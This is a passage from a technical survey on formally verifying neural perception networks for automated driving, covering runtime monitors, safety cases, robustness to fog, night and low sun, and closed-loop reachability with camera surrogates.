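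Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to be verifiable (simple enough to prove correct), tolerant (intervening only when necessary) and sensitive (protecting the car in a wide range of conditions). A feature monitor is easy to verify because it consists of a few hundred comparisons, but the error rates above suggest that tolerance and sensitivity are much harder to achieve. An emergency stop on an empty motorway is itself dangerous, and handing over to the driver is also a problem because people who only supervise a system become less attentive.

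Their alternative requires the main system to justify each action with physical evidence. To continue straight ahead, for example, it must submit laser measurements that cover the path and show no obstacle, and a small verified program checks them. The sensors sign their measurements so that the main system cannot alter them. This avoids the question of whether the features are familiar, but the evidence is easier to define for a free path than for the correct waypoint on a bend.

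The right response to a warning also depends on the network's role. For a standby such as the Audi network, while the conventional system is driving, a warning only means that the backup is temporarily unavailable. If the conventional system has failed and the network is driving, the car has nothing to switch to after a warning, unless it can stop safely without the network. Engineers therefore need to test the monitor and the fallback together. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) presents an architecture for automated vehicles that can switch to a deterministic fallback path after a warning, but its first evaluation covered the monitors separately and did not validate the switch.

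### The conditional proof in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nn-dependability-kit, which the Audi study adapted for its proofs, includes a template for such an argument. Cheng and colleagues draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links goals to the strategies, assumptions and evidence that support them.

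The top goal of the safety argument is that the network functions correctly, assuming the software and hardware have no faults. The argument follows the network's life cycle, with separate goals for data preparation, training and validation, testing and generalisation, and operation. Formal verification provides evidence for the testing and generalisation phase, if experts can formally state their domain knowledge. The runtime monitor provides evidence for the operation phase.

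The template needs two changes before it can include a conditional proof. It should link the proof to the monitor, which it puts in a separate branch, because the conditional proof is worth little without the monitor. It also needs a monitor that can check the ranges and differences that the Audi proof assumes, which the toolkit's own monitor cannot do because it stores on/off patterns. Cheng and colleagues say the diagram may be incomplete and is meant as a basis for extensions.

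For the standard property, the claim could read: "On a sharp right bend in the operational design domain, the car never follows a far-left waypoint from the network." The argument for this claim would need at least the following parts.

| What must be true | Evidence |
|---|---|
| No vector in the feature set that h accepts leads to the forbidden output | The solver's result, ideally confirmed by a second verifier |
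| h recognises sharp right bends | Its miss rate on new, independently labelled bends |
| The car uses an output only if the vector is in the feature set | Verification and tests of the monitor, with the same network version as in the proof |
| The car stays safe after a warning | Tests of the fallback, including long series of warnings |
| Warnings are rare enough | The number of false warnings per hour on recorded drives |
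| "Far left" covers every dangerous waypoint | An analysis of the vehicle's motion |

Only the first row is a mathematical proof. Suppose an engineer collects 1,000 images of sharp right bends, one per bend. The monitor warns on 30 of them, and h misses 97 of the other 970. The proof then covers 873 images, and the fallback must handle the 30 with warnings. The remaining 97 have neither a proof nor a warning, so the claim depends on ordinary tests for them. A safety case that reported only "property proved" would leave out these 97 images. A low warning rate isn't evidence for h either, because the monitor doesn't check whether h is right.

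In practice, engineers may find formal verification the hardest part to supply. Sahu and colleagues applied the toolkit in two real projects, the retina network and a system that detects incidents in road tunnels. Neither project used the formal verification, mainly because the teams did not understand the network's features well enough to specify properties. Only the retina project used the monitor, because human operators already checked the tunnel system's output.

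### Where the evidence fits in the safety standards

Earlier safety methods are poorly suited to such a network. Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that traditional safety engineering relies on a human who can take over, and that certification calls for a complete and correct specification before a system goes into operation, which nobody can supply for camera images.

ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, so it is relevant to the processor and the monitor's code. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault. For example, a network that steers left on a right bend because of worn markings may be running exactly as its developers built it. The miss rate of h and the behaviour on unfamiliar roads also fall under ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, specifically covers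 artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case, so the whole table above could form part of the argument it calls for. ISO/IEC 24029-2 relates most closely to the proof itself because it describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. A solver's result could serve as that kind of evidence, but the learned condition and the data-derived feature set would still need the supporting evidence in the other rows.

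## Verifying across fog, darkness and low sun

The Audi proof covers fog and darkness only as far as its training data did. For weather and light, an engineer can verify the whole network without cutting it or using an input classifier. This works if a single number describes how strong the fog is, because a verifier can then check every value of that number at once. Ghalan and colleagues did this for fog, night and low sun. Their networks output a steering command rather than affordances, but the same description of the images would work for a network that outputs a waypoint.

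### A clear image, a degraded image and the blends between them

The method starts with two images from exactly the same camera position, one in clear conditions and one in fog, for example. Together they define a disturbance family:

x(s) = clear + s · (degraded − clear), with s from 0 to 1

The image is clear at s = 0, has full-strength fog at s = 1, and is a blend of the two in between, so all pixels change together. Suppose that, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, fog dims a lane marking from 0.9 to 0.6 and brightens the asphalt beside it from 0.3 to 0.5. At s = 0.5, the marking has a brightness of 0.75 and the asphalt 0.4, so the marking is fainter but still visible. A pixel-wise ball around the clear image would need a radius of 0.3 to include the foggy image, but it would then also include an image in which the marking and the asphalt both have a brightness of 0.6, so the marking is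 invisible.

The verifier now has one unknown, s, instead of thousands of pixels, and it can split the range of s as finely as necessary. Ghalan and colleagues used CROWN's linear bounds in their basic form and cut the range into 16 parts at each camera position. With only four parts, one bound was 1.07 times the permitted value. Optimising the slopes of the bounds took far longer and gained almost nothing.

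Both images have to come from a simulator, because a real car can't return to exactly the same position in different weather with nothing else changed. Ghalan and colleagues considered a public dataset that pairs bad-weather photographs with clear views of the same places, but the paired photographs came from separate drives, so they also differed in viewpoint and scene. Rain was unsuitable because the simulator draws it partly at random.

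They also tried to compute the foggy image from a standard formula. The result resembled the simulator's fog reasonably well, accounting for about 85% of the variation in brightness on the road, but the network reacted much more strongly to it than to the simulated fog. Formulas for night failed in the same way. The study doesn't compare the simulator's fog with real fog, so the network might also react differently to those two.

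### Four small networks on two roads

The study used two roads in the CARLA simulator. One is a highway loop, which the car drove in both directions. The other is a 2.3-kilometre lap of an urban arterial road with tighter bends, where a conventional controller took over at the two intersections. The networks controlled only the steering, which they updated five times a second, while the car held a constant speed of 8.9408 metres per second (20 mph).

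For each road, Ghalan and colleagues first trained a large teacher network to imitate a controller that was given the route. They let the network drive, recorded the controller's correction whenever the network strayed, and added these examples to the training data. They then distilled the teacher by training smaller networks to reproduce its outputs. Each road has a clear-trained network, trained only on clear images, and a mixed-trained network, whose training images also included fog, night and low sun. The highway networks have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs. The arterial networks needed larger images to stay in their lane and have 50,944 and 101,888 ReLUs.

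Of the three conditions, low sun changed the images of the arterial road the most because the terrain shaded the whole road. At night, the car's headlights made about a quarter of the pixels brighter than in daylight.

### From the lane margin to a steering tolerance

The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the simulated car, a Tesla Model 3, is 2.164 metres wide including its mirrors. A centred car therefore has (3.5 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 metres of clearance on either side.

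To turn this distance into a limit on steering, let v be the speed, L the wheelbase (the distance between the axles) and e a constant steering error in radians. The error turns the car at a rate of about v · e / L, so after t seconds the heading is wrong by v · e · t / L. The car then drifts sideways at v times the heading error. Added up over T seconds, the drift is

y = v² · T² · e / (2L)

With a wheelbase of 3.005 metres and T = 1.85 seconds, the car drifts about 45.5 metres per radian of steering error. It uses up the 0.668 metres at an error of 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees. The network expresses steering as a fraction of a 70-degree limit, so the tolerance is

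0.84 / 70 = 0.0120

The horizon T is the time a steering error is assumed to last before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T on the highway, using the steering bias at which laps began to fail, and kept the same value for the arterial road.

They applied the tolerance to an average over the lap. At each analysed position, they took the difference between the network's steering on the blended image and its steering on the clear image. The verifier certifies a network for a condition (not in the regulatory sense) if the average of these differences stays between −0.0120 and 0.0120 for every choice of strengths, even if the strength differs at each position.

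The arterial lap has 133 such positions, so even ten strengths at each would give 10^133 combinations. The worst average is the average of the worst values at each position, so the verifier can bound each position separately instead of checking every combination. This requires 133 × 16 = 2,128 bounds, which take a few minutes to compute on one graphics processor, roughly as long as driving one network in one condition in the simulator.

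### Driving results and verdicts

Each network drove three laps in each condition and failed if it left its lane even once. The table shows the largest distance from the lane centre, converted to centimetres. The limit is 67 cm.

| Network and condition | Highway driving | Highway verdict | Arterial driving | Arterial verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained, clear | 28 cm | certified | 42 cm | certified |
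| Clear-trained, fog | 40 cm | certified | left lane | refused |
| Clear-trained, night | left lane | refused | left lane | refused |
| Clear-trained, low sun | left lane | refused | left lane | refused |
| Mixed-trained, clear | 12 cm | certified | 40 cm | certified |
| Mixed-trained, fog | 11 cm | certified | 59 cm | refused |
| Mixed-trained, night | 26 cm | certified | 30 cm | refused |
| Mixed-trained, low sun | 16 cm | certified | 67 cm | certified |

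The four certificates for clear conditions are trivial, because they compare the steering on a clear image with itself. In ten of the other twelve cases, the verifier's result matches whether the network stayed in its lane, and no network that left its lane was certified. Both mismatches involve the mixed-trained arterial network, which stayed in its lane in fog and at night but was not certified for either condition.

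The distances match the verdicts less closely. On the arterial road, the mixed-trained network was certified for low sun, where it drifted the full margin, but not for night, where it stayed within 30 centimetres. Part of the reason is probably that the bound measures only how much a condition changes the steering. It doesn't include errors the network already makes in clear conditions, where it strayed 40 centimetres.

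Fog on the arterial road remained difficult despite every change Ghalan and colleagues made. They distilled another sixteen mixed-trained networks and drove 83 laps against a stricter standard, but none of the networks passed. They attribute the difference between this road and the highway to the arterial road's sharper bends, the tightest of which have a radius of 22 to 27 metres, compared with 45 to 63 metres on the highway. A certificate for one road is therefore weak evidence about another.

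### Failures predicted at intermediate strengths

Ghalan and colleagues then searched for the strength that caused the largest average deviation. For the network trained in clear conditions, this deviation peaked below full strength on the arterial road. In the following table, a value of 1 equals the tolerance.

| Condition | Deviation at s = 1 | Largest deviation at any uniform strength |
|---|---|---|
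| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01 at s = 0.41 |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87 at s = 0.60 |

Both cases would have passed a check of only the clear and fully degraded images. On the highway, no intermediate strength was worse than full degradation.

The search also explains the two refusals for the network that drove cleanly. Its average deviation stays within the tolerance at any uniform strength of fog or darkness. But if the strength can vary between positions so that the steering deviates in the same direction at every position, the average reaches 1.179 in fog and −1.210 at night. The network produces these values on actual blends, so a tighter bound would still include them. Real fog can be patchy, but it is unlikely to vary in just this pattern for two kilometres.

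The car drove its laps with the fog or low sun at full strength, so Ghalan and colleagues are wrong to use the intermediate strengths to explain why the clear-trained network left its lane. At full strength, the average deviation was only 0.69 of the tolerance in fog and 0.37 in low sun. By their criterion the car should have stayed in its lane, yet it left it on every lap. The clear-trained highway network in low sun appears to be a third case, since its average deviation exceeded the tolerance only when the strength varied along the road. In two or three of the five failures, the criterion therefore gives the wrong answer for the condition in which the car actually drove. The verdict was still correct because the family also contains other conditions.

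Nobody yet knows whether the car would leave its lane at s = 0.41 or s = 0.60. Ghalan and colleagues did not test driving at these strengths but plan to in later work.

### What an average over the lap can hide

If fog changed the steering by ten times the tolerance at one of the 133 positions and had no effect elsewhere, the average would rise by only 10 / 133 = 0.075 times the tolerance, and the network would receive its certificate. The positions are 1.6 seconds, or about 14 metres, apart. If the deviation lasted until the next position, the car would move nearly five metres sideways.

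Ghalan and colleagues chose averaging after testing the single worst image. That test led them to reject networks that drove cleanly and to rank two cases in the wrong order, and changing the threshold would not have corrected this. They also argue that a brief error in one direction followed by one in the other hardly affects the car's path, while a lasting bias carries it out of the lane.

That is a good argument against judging single images, but it doesn't justify averaging over a whole lap. The tolerance assumes an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, while the 133 positions cover more than 200 seconds of driving. Averaging over stretches of about two seconds would match the derivation better, though it would need more closely spaced positions. When s is the same at every position, deviations to the left and right could cancel in the average, which might be why the values at s = 1 were so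 low on laps that failed. The certified bound avoids this because the verifier can set s to 0 at any position that would reduce the total.

The horizon is a further weakness. Ghalan and colleagues fitted it on the highway, so the highway verdicts don't test it independently. They point out that those verdicts would be the same for any horizon within a window whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end, which suggests that the bounds at least separate the failing networks from the passing ones. The arterial results are more sensitive to the horizon. A horizon of 1.5 seconds, which lies in the same window and is a typical reaction time for a surprised driver, would raise the tolerance to 0.0183. The fog deviation would fall from 1.01 to 0.66, and the two deviations that led to refusals of the cleanly driving network would fall to about 0.8. Only the failure in low sun would remain, at 1.23.

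### Why a half blend is not fog of half density

In the standard fog formula, the share of light that reaches the camera from an object falls exponentially with both distance and fog density. Halving the density therefore turns each share into its square root. Suppose full fog lets through 81% of the light from a nearby lane marking and 4% from a distant one. Fog of half the density lets through 90% and 20%. A half blend, which averages the clear and foggy images, gives 90.5% and 52%, so the nearby road looks about right and the distant road looks much too clear.

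Blending images also misrepresents low sun. As the sun sinks, the edge of a shadow moves across the road, but a blend of the first and last images shows the whole shadow at partial strength, with its edge in a fixed place.

A failure at s = 0.41 may therefore occur on an image that no fog would produce, and a certificate does not strictly cover real fog of intermediate density. One remedy is to render several intermediate densities in the simulator and blend only between neighbouring ones. The verifier would still handle one unknown at a time, and the blends would stay closer to images the simulator could produce.

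### Brightness and camera movement

The idea of replacing pixel-wise balls with a physical quantity is older than this study. In 2020, Jeet Mohapatra and colleagues verified image classifiers against changes in brightness and contrast, among others. Such a change turns each pixel value p into

a · p + b

where a sets the contrast and b the brightness. This is as easy for a verifier as a blend because it is linear in the two unknowns. Their method, Semantify-NN, also handled rotations, but Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, note that its bounds on geometric changes were often loose.

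Camera movement is harder to verify because it shifts the image across the pixels. The camera in the CARLA study produces images 640 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, so turning it by one degree shifts the centre of the image by 5.6 pixels. During that turn, a single pixel can change from asphalt to white paint and back. A blend of the images from the start and end of the turn would show two faint markings instead of one marking halfway between them.

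Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) solved this for flat surfaces, such as traffic signs and road markings, in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. For these surfaces, an exact formula maps each pixel of the new image to its source point in the original. They sample each pixel's brightness over the range of movement and fit a few straight lines above and below the samples. They then use a limit on how fast the brightness can change to calculate how far it could go past each line between samples, and shift the line outward by that amount. The shifted lines enclose every value the brightness can take over the range, so a verifier can use them as sound bounds.

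This method certified few of the networks' answers. When the camera could turn sideways by up to 5 degrees, the proof succeeded for 25% of images of handwritten digits and 7% of small photographs of objects. For the verifier competition's traffic-sign networks, it never succeeded under any of six kinds of movement of up to 5 degrees or one metre, though 178 of those cases remain undecided because the verifier ran out of time. For a network that checks whether a runway is visible, the verifier proved that the answer stayed correct for 16% of images when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres, and for 1% when it turned by up to one degree. That network had no special training for robustness.

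The high success rate on the competition's indoor benchmark applies only to tiny camera movements. Kaulen and colleagues give 0.00025 degrees as a typical rotation, and a car's camera rotates far more than that whenever the car brakes or crosses a bump.

The formula for flat surfaces doesn't allow one object to move in front of another. Estornell and colleagues therefore divide the image into objects, bound each object's movement separately and then recombine them. For a driving network, this could let the car ahead move independently of the road. They tested the method on networks with six fully connected layers and images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, in simple simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Computing the image bounds took up to 26 seconds per time step. The method also requires specifying in advance how each object moves in the image, which is much harder on a public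 road than in these tasks.

*Perception with Guarantees* (2026) addresses the reverse problem of calculating a certified estimate of the camera's pose from an image. The estimate covers all six dimensions of the pose, three for position and three for orientation.

An engineer can also use a trained generator to supply the images. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a network to compress simulated driving images into a few numbers and reconstruct the images from them. They grouped these numbers by the driver's action, such as a left turn, and used α,β-CROWN to analyse the reconstructing part and the driving network together. To cover changes in brightness, rotation, shifts and motion blur, they added altered images to the training data. A single proof then covers both a condition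 such as "left turn" and a disturbance. However, it covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include a real camera image.

### Limits on several outputs together

The CARLA networks have one output, while a direct perception network has several, whose errors can offset or reinforce each other. Take again the network that outputs a waypoint position w and a heading h, both positive to the left. One degree of heading moves the car about 0.1 metres sideways over the next six metres. If fog changes the outputs by Δw and Δh, a reasonable limit might be

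−0.5 ≤ Δw + 0.1 · Δh ≤ 0.5

Separate limits of 0.25 metres for the waypoint and 2.5 degrees for the heading would guarantee this. However, a change of 0.4 metres to the left and 2 degrees to the right would break the waypoint limit, even though the sum is only 0.2. Some networks that meet the actual requirement would therefore fail the separate limits.

Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, measured how much this matters for a network that locates 23 points on a parked aeroplane, from which another program calculates the aeroplane's position relative to the camera. The network has about 657,000 parameters and takes images of 64 by 64 pixels. Its input set extends the blend of two images to more than two:

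x = w0 · x0 + w1 · x1 + … + wn · xn

Here x0 is the original image, the other images are altered versions of it, and the weights are at least 0 and add up to 1. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) introduced this set to represent changes in weather, light, motion blur and dust on the lens. Luo and Liu added people and vehicles to the scene. They described the permitted combinations of errors with linear inequalities and used a MILP to search for a combination that violates them.

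The table gives their results with one added object that did not cover the aeroplane. The share "passed by sampling" comes from running the network on 100 random blends per image, so it is an upper limit on the share that any method could prove.

| Permitted rotation error | Passed by sampling | Proved jointly | Proved point by point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 100% | 99.5% | 47.5% |
| 5° | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
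| 2° | 100% | 71.6% | 0% |
| 1° | 88.7% | 10.3% | 0% |

The permitted position error shrinks in the same proportion, from 4 metres in two directions and 20 metres in the third. The joint proof is clearly better but also fails for most images at one degree, where the verifier's bounds on the network become too loose. It also does worse when the added objects cover part of the aeroplane. With four such objects in the set, it succeeded for only 51.6% of images even at the widest tolerance. Luo and Liu tested brightness changes of only one or two steps on the usual scale of 256, far smaller than the change at nightfall.

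An engineer could use the same input set to combine fog and low sun, with one weight for each. This would raise the number of parts per camera position from 16 to as many as 16 × 16 = 256, which is still manageable. A joint limit on waypoint and heading would add little computation, since the verifier only has to bound one more weighted sum. The engineer would first have to work out from the controller and the vehicle's motion how many degrees of heading it takes to offset a metre of waypoint error.

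## Verifying the network together with the vehicle's motion

A car can leave its lane even if each output of its network is acceptable on its own. Suppose a network outputs a waypoint straight ahead for every image of a straight road. None of these outputs is close to the forbidden hard left. But if the car points one degree away from the lane's direction, it drifts 1.7 centimetres sideways for every metre it travels. With the 67 centimetres of clearance from the CARLA study, it reaches the edge of the lane after 38 metres, which takes less than two seconds at 72 km/h.

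Each output also moves the vehicle and so changes the next image, which forms a closed loop. After a car has drifted, its camera views the lane from an angle that may be rare in the training data, so the next estimate may be worse. This feedback can also help, as it did for the TORCS car, whose controller kept correcting scattered errors. A safe output range for each image is therefore not enough to keep the car on the road, and it isn't always necessary, so the engineer has to verify the closed loop.

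### One step of the closed loop

The state s consists of the few numbers that describe the vehicle's motion, such as its distance from the lane centre and its heading. In each step, the camera P takes an image that depends on the state and on conditions e such as the light. The network f computes the affordances, the controller C turns them into a command, and the vehicle moves according to its dynamics D:

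next s = D(s, C(f(P(s, e))))

The safety requirement becomes a condition on the vehicle's state. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) point out that a lane is hard to define in terms of pixels, whereas "the car stays within its lane" is a simple inequality. The engineer needs a description of the camera instead of an input classifier.

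An emergency-braking benchmark from Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, is simple enough to calculate by hand. A car approaches a stationary obstacle, and its state consists of the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. Twenty times a second, a network estimates d from a camera image. The controller uses this estimate and the true speed to set the brake command u, a number between 0 and 1. With the constants that Akinwande and colleagues read from the published model, one step is

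next d = d − 0.05 · v

next v = v − 0.05 · (2.53 + 5.40 · u)

At 20 m/s, the car moves 1 metre per step. Full braking slows it by 7.93 m/s², so it needs

20² / (2 × 7.93) = 25.2 metres

to stop. (The benchmark's equations give 25.7 metres because they hold the speed constant within each step.)

A controller might brake fully as soon as the estimated distance falls to 27 metres. If the estimate is correct, the car stops in time. If the network overestimates the distance by 3 metres, the obstacle is only 24 metres away when braking starts, and the car hits it at 4.4 m/s (16 km/h). An underestimate of 3 metres only makes the car stop early. At 10 m/s, when the car needs 6.3 metres to stop, neither error does any harm. The acceptable size of an error therefore depends on its direction and on the state of the car, which a single error limit for all images does not take into account.

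### Carrying a set of states forward or backward

A simulation follows one starting state, while a verifier follows a set of them. The reachable set after k steps contains every state the vehicle could be in, for any starting state in the set and any sequence of conditions. The system is safe up to a given time if no reachable set up to then contains an unsafe state.

Suppose bound propagation through the network and controller shows that the brake command lies between 0.4 and 0.6 for all states with a distance between 29.4 and 30 metres and a speed between 19.8 and 20.1 m/s. After one step, the distance lies between 28.40 and 29.01 metres and the speed between 19.51 and 19.87 m/s. The speed range has grown from 0.30 to 0.35 m/s because the bounds allow a range of brake commands. A full stop from 20 m/s takes about 50 steps. If the range grew by the same amount in each step, it would be 2.7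 m/s wider after those 50 steps.

Some of this growth is an artefact of the calculation. To find the highest speed, it combines the fastest car with the weakest braking, although a sensible controller would brake harder when the car is faster. The same weakness made the interval bounds on the four-neuron network too wide, but here the excess carries over into the next step.

Backward analysis starts from the unsafe states and works out which earlier states could lead to them. If none of these earlier states is a possible starting state, the system is safe. In the braking example, a car travelling at 20 m/s, 25 metres from the obstacle, is in one of these earlier states whatever the controller does. Backward analysis also accumulates errors, but the verifier can combine it with forward analysis. It can carry the starting set forward for part of the time and then use backward analysis to show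 that no state in the result can reach the obstacle in the time that remains.

### Camera surrogates and the taxiing aircraft

The camera is the only part of the loop without a usable formula. In 2022, Sydney Katz and colleagues replaced it with a camera surrogate, a generative model that maps the vehicle's state to an image. Together, the surrogate and the perception network form a larger network with only a few inputs, which a verifier can analyse. Cai and colleagues explain that nobody can formalise a statement about all images of a car 5 metres ahead, but limiting it to the images a particular generator can produce makes it precise.

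Katz and colleagues tested the idea on an aircraft taxiing along a runway. The network reads an image of 8 by 16 grey pixels from a camera on the wing. It estimates the aircraft's sideways distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ, so its outputs are affordances like those of a driving network. The controller computes the steering angle from the two estimates:

φ = −0.74 · (estimated p) − 0.44 · (estimated θ)

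If the network's estimate of p is always 1 metre too high, the aircraft settles on a course parallel to the centre line and 1 metre from it. The requirement was for the aircraft to stay within 10 metres of the centre line while moving at 5 m/s.

The surrogate was a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator that learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. It was trained on images from a flight simulator, and its inputs were the state and two latent variables, extra numbers that account for differences between images taken in the same state. To keep the analysis feasible, Katz and colleagues trained a smaller network to imitate the GAN. They then divided the starting positions and headings into a 128 by 128 grid of cells and computed which cells the aircraft could reach from each one.

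Cai and colleagues found two reasons why this method overestimates the reachable set. Within each step, it bounds the steering command without tracking which state leads to which command, as in the braking calculation above. After each step, it expands the result to fill whole grid cells. In their illustration, the true reachable set after two steps is smaller than three cells, but the method marks nine as reachable.

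They reduced the excess within a step by adding the equations of motion to the network as a further layer, so that the verifier bounds the next state directly. This can fail if the equations contain a tangent, as the aircraft's do, because the bounds on the tangent become infinite when the bounds on the steering angle are loose enough to include 90 degrees. For moderately sized ReLU networks, Cai and colleagues offer an exact analysis that avoids this problem. They also joined several steps of the loop into one large network, which they call unrolling, to round to whole cells less often.

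The earlier method's final reachable set for the aircraft was 175% larger than the later method's. On the braking benchmark, the earlier method could not prove any state safe.

### Ten thousand cells of emergency braking

The braking benchmark covers distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s, divided into 10,000 cells of 0.6 metres by 0.3 m/s. To verify a cell, the verifier must show that the car stops in time from every state in the cell and for every image the surrogate can produce. One simulated collision falsifies the cell. The table gives the results that Akinwande and colleagues report.

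| Surrogate | Method | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Akinwande and colleagues begin with 5,000 simulations per cell, which find nearly all the collisions. On the remaining cells they try forward analysis, then splitting into smaller cells, then unrolling, and finally backward analysis. Backward analysis verified the most cells on the greyscale benchmark, 3,774. Forward analysis alone verified 2,208, splitting and better-tuned bounds another 551, and unrolling only three. They do not yet know why unrolling helped so little.

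Roughly nine in ten of the falsified cells reflect the limits of the brakes rather than the network's performance. Even with full braking from the first moment, a car hits the obstacle if it starts closer than v² / (2 × 7.93), and these states fill 31.5% of the grid.

The colour result is incomplete mainly because 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells have not yet been analysed. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the full benchmark would take about 3,600 GPU-hours if the last cells need as much computation as they did in greyscale.

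The only complete proof on this benchmark also depends on the less realistic images, which look little like the road. Akinwande and colleagues compared generated images with held-out simulated camera frames on a standard index of structural similarity, where 1 means identical. The greyscale GAN used in that proof scored only 0.449. They observe that the GANs reproduce the scene's average brightness but lose its structure. Their colour world model scored 0.823, but the proof for that surrogate is unfinished.

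### Variation in the generated images

A surrogate must produce more than one image for each state, because the light and background can change while the distance stays the same. In a GAN, the latent variables supply this variation, but they have no physical meaning. The greyscale braking GAN has four, each between −0.01 and 0.01, and it is unknown which weather or light conditions those ranges cover.

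Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the latent variables, so their deterministic world model generates exactly one image for each state. During training, they covered small patches of each real image to measure how much the controller's command changed, and gave more weight to the pixels that affected it most. They also penalised differences between the controller's commands for the real and generated images.

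In the study's own braking task, brake commands computed from the deterministic model's images differed from the correct ones by 0.025 on average, compared with 0.123 for a GAN's images. The verifier's bounds on how safely the car stopped were also nearly four times tighter with the deterministic model. But the comparison favors that model, because some of the extra width in the GAN's bounds may come from real variation, which a model that generates only one image per state leaves out. A proof that uses such a model does not cover changes in lighting, for example.

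The surrogate also depends on the controller that it helps to verify. When Geng and colleagues gave too much weight to the penalty for mismatched commands, the surrogate's images became inaccurate, but the controller's commands still matched. The surrogate had learned to reproduce the controller's responses instead of the camera's images. An engineer who changed the controller would probably have to train a new surrogate as well.

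Even with tighter bounds, the verification remained difficult. Geng and colleagues started the car only 6 to 8 metres from the obstacle at 6 to 6.4 m/s, let the brake strength vary, and followed the car for two seconds. After 800 seconds of computing, their best method had left 56% of the starting states undecided. On average, 78% of the excess in the braking bounds came from the generated images and the network that processed them, and the rest came from the equations of motion.

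The stochastic world model of Akinwande and colleagues keeps the variation but ties it to a physical quantity. In the colour benchmark, the only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, so a verified cell is safe, within the surrogate, for every sun height in that range. The verifier lets the sun height change freely at every step, so the proof covers even a jump from the horizon to the zenith in a twentieth of a second. This freedom makes safety harder to prove, but the proof remains valid. The model has 28,591 parameters and was trained on 150 simulated drives in a single virtual town. The controller braked the car on these drives, but Akinwande and colleagues did not tune the model to it.

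An engineer might also consider the trained generator that Parameshwaran and Wang used to verify single driving decisions. It takes learned numbers that describe an image as input, rather than the car's position, so closed-loop verification would also need a way to relate the two. Akinwande and colleagues judge that earlier alternatives to the GAN, including this generator, either miss some of the variation in real images or are too hard to verify in a closed loop.

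### The price of a better perception network

The network that estimates the distance affects the computation needed for verification as much as the surrogate does. Akinwande and colleagues compared three such networks on the colour benchmark and gave each about 10 GPU-hours.

| Perception network | Parameters | Cells verified | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 38 cm |
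| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 38 cm |
| Attention, as published with the benchmark | 1.73 million | 10 | 17 cm |

The two small networks are equally accurate, but the verifier proves fewer than half as many cells for the one with attention. The large network's average error is less than half that of the others, but the verifier proves only a twelfth as many cells for it as for the convolutional network. The colour results in the earlier table used the convolutional network. Nobody has yet verified the colour benchmark with the network that Cai and colleagues designed it for.

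A car maker has to choose between the more accurate network, which probably makes the car safer, and the less accurate one, which has a better proof. The convolutional network's average error of 38 centimetres is less than the car travels in one step at 20 m/s, so the network may still be good enough for braking. That depends on its largest errors, but the table gives only averages.

### Replacing the network with a bound on its error

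An engineer can also leave the images out of the closed-loop proof and instead assume a perception contract, which limits how far the network's estimate may be from the true value in each state of the vehicle.

Suppose p is the car's distance from the lane centre, and at each step the controller removes a fifth of the estimated distance. If the estimate is p + e, where e is the error, then

next p = p − 0.2 · (p + e) = 0.8 · p − 0.2 · e

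If e always lies between −0.3 and 0.3 metres, a car within 0.5 metres of the centre will be within 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46 metres of it after the next step, so the car never leaves the half-metre band. A set of states that the system cannot leave once inside is called an invariant. The proof involves no images, but it requires the error limit to hold for every image the camera takes while the car is in the band.

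Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, generalise this calculation to linear systems with several state variables. If the estimation error lies between −η and η, the set X of possible states becomes

next X = (A + BK) · X ⊕ (−BK) · [−η, η] ⊕ E · W

Here A and B describe the vehicle, K is the controller, E · W stands for outside disturbances, and ⊕ adds every element of one set to every element of the other. In the lane example, A + BK is 0.8 and −BK is 0.2.

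They applied the formula to an electric motor whose speed and current had to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. With an error limit of 0.05, they could prove three of four controllers safe for the next 15 steps, although all four were stable in the usual sense. When the limit was raised to 0.1, they could no longer prove one of those three safe. The perception team can use a result like this to set a target for the network's accuracy.

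Wang and colleagues also showed how to prove such an error limit, but only on a small network that decides whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. They let each pixel change by 0.01 and computed how far the output could move. For the most stable version of the network, the limit was about 0.1 on average and 0.29 in the worst case, on a scale where 0 means even and 1 means odd. They did not connect this network to the motor. The calculation assumes that the network is exactly right on the unchanged image, so it leaves out the ordinary errors that matter most in driving.

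### A contract for lane keeping

Hsieh and colleagues worked with a much larger network, LaneNet, in a simulation of a small electric car. LaneNet finds the lane markings in an image of 512 by 256 pixels, and further software turns them into the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading relative to the lane. They divided the states with up to 1.2 metres of offset and 15 degrees of heading into as many as 160 cells and constructed a contract for each cell:

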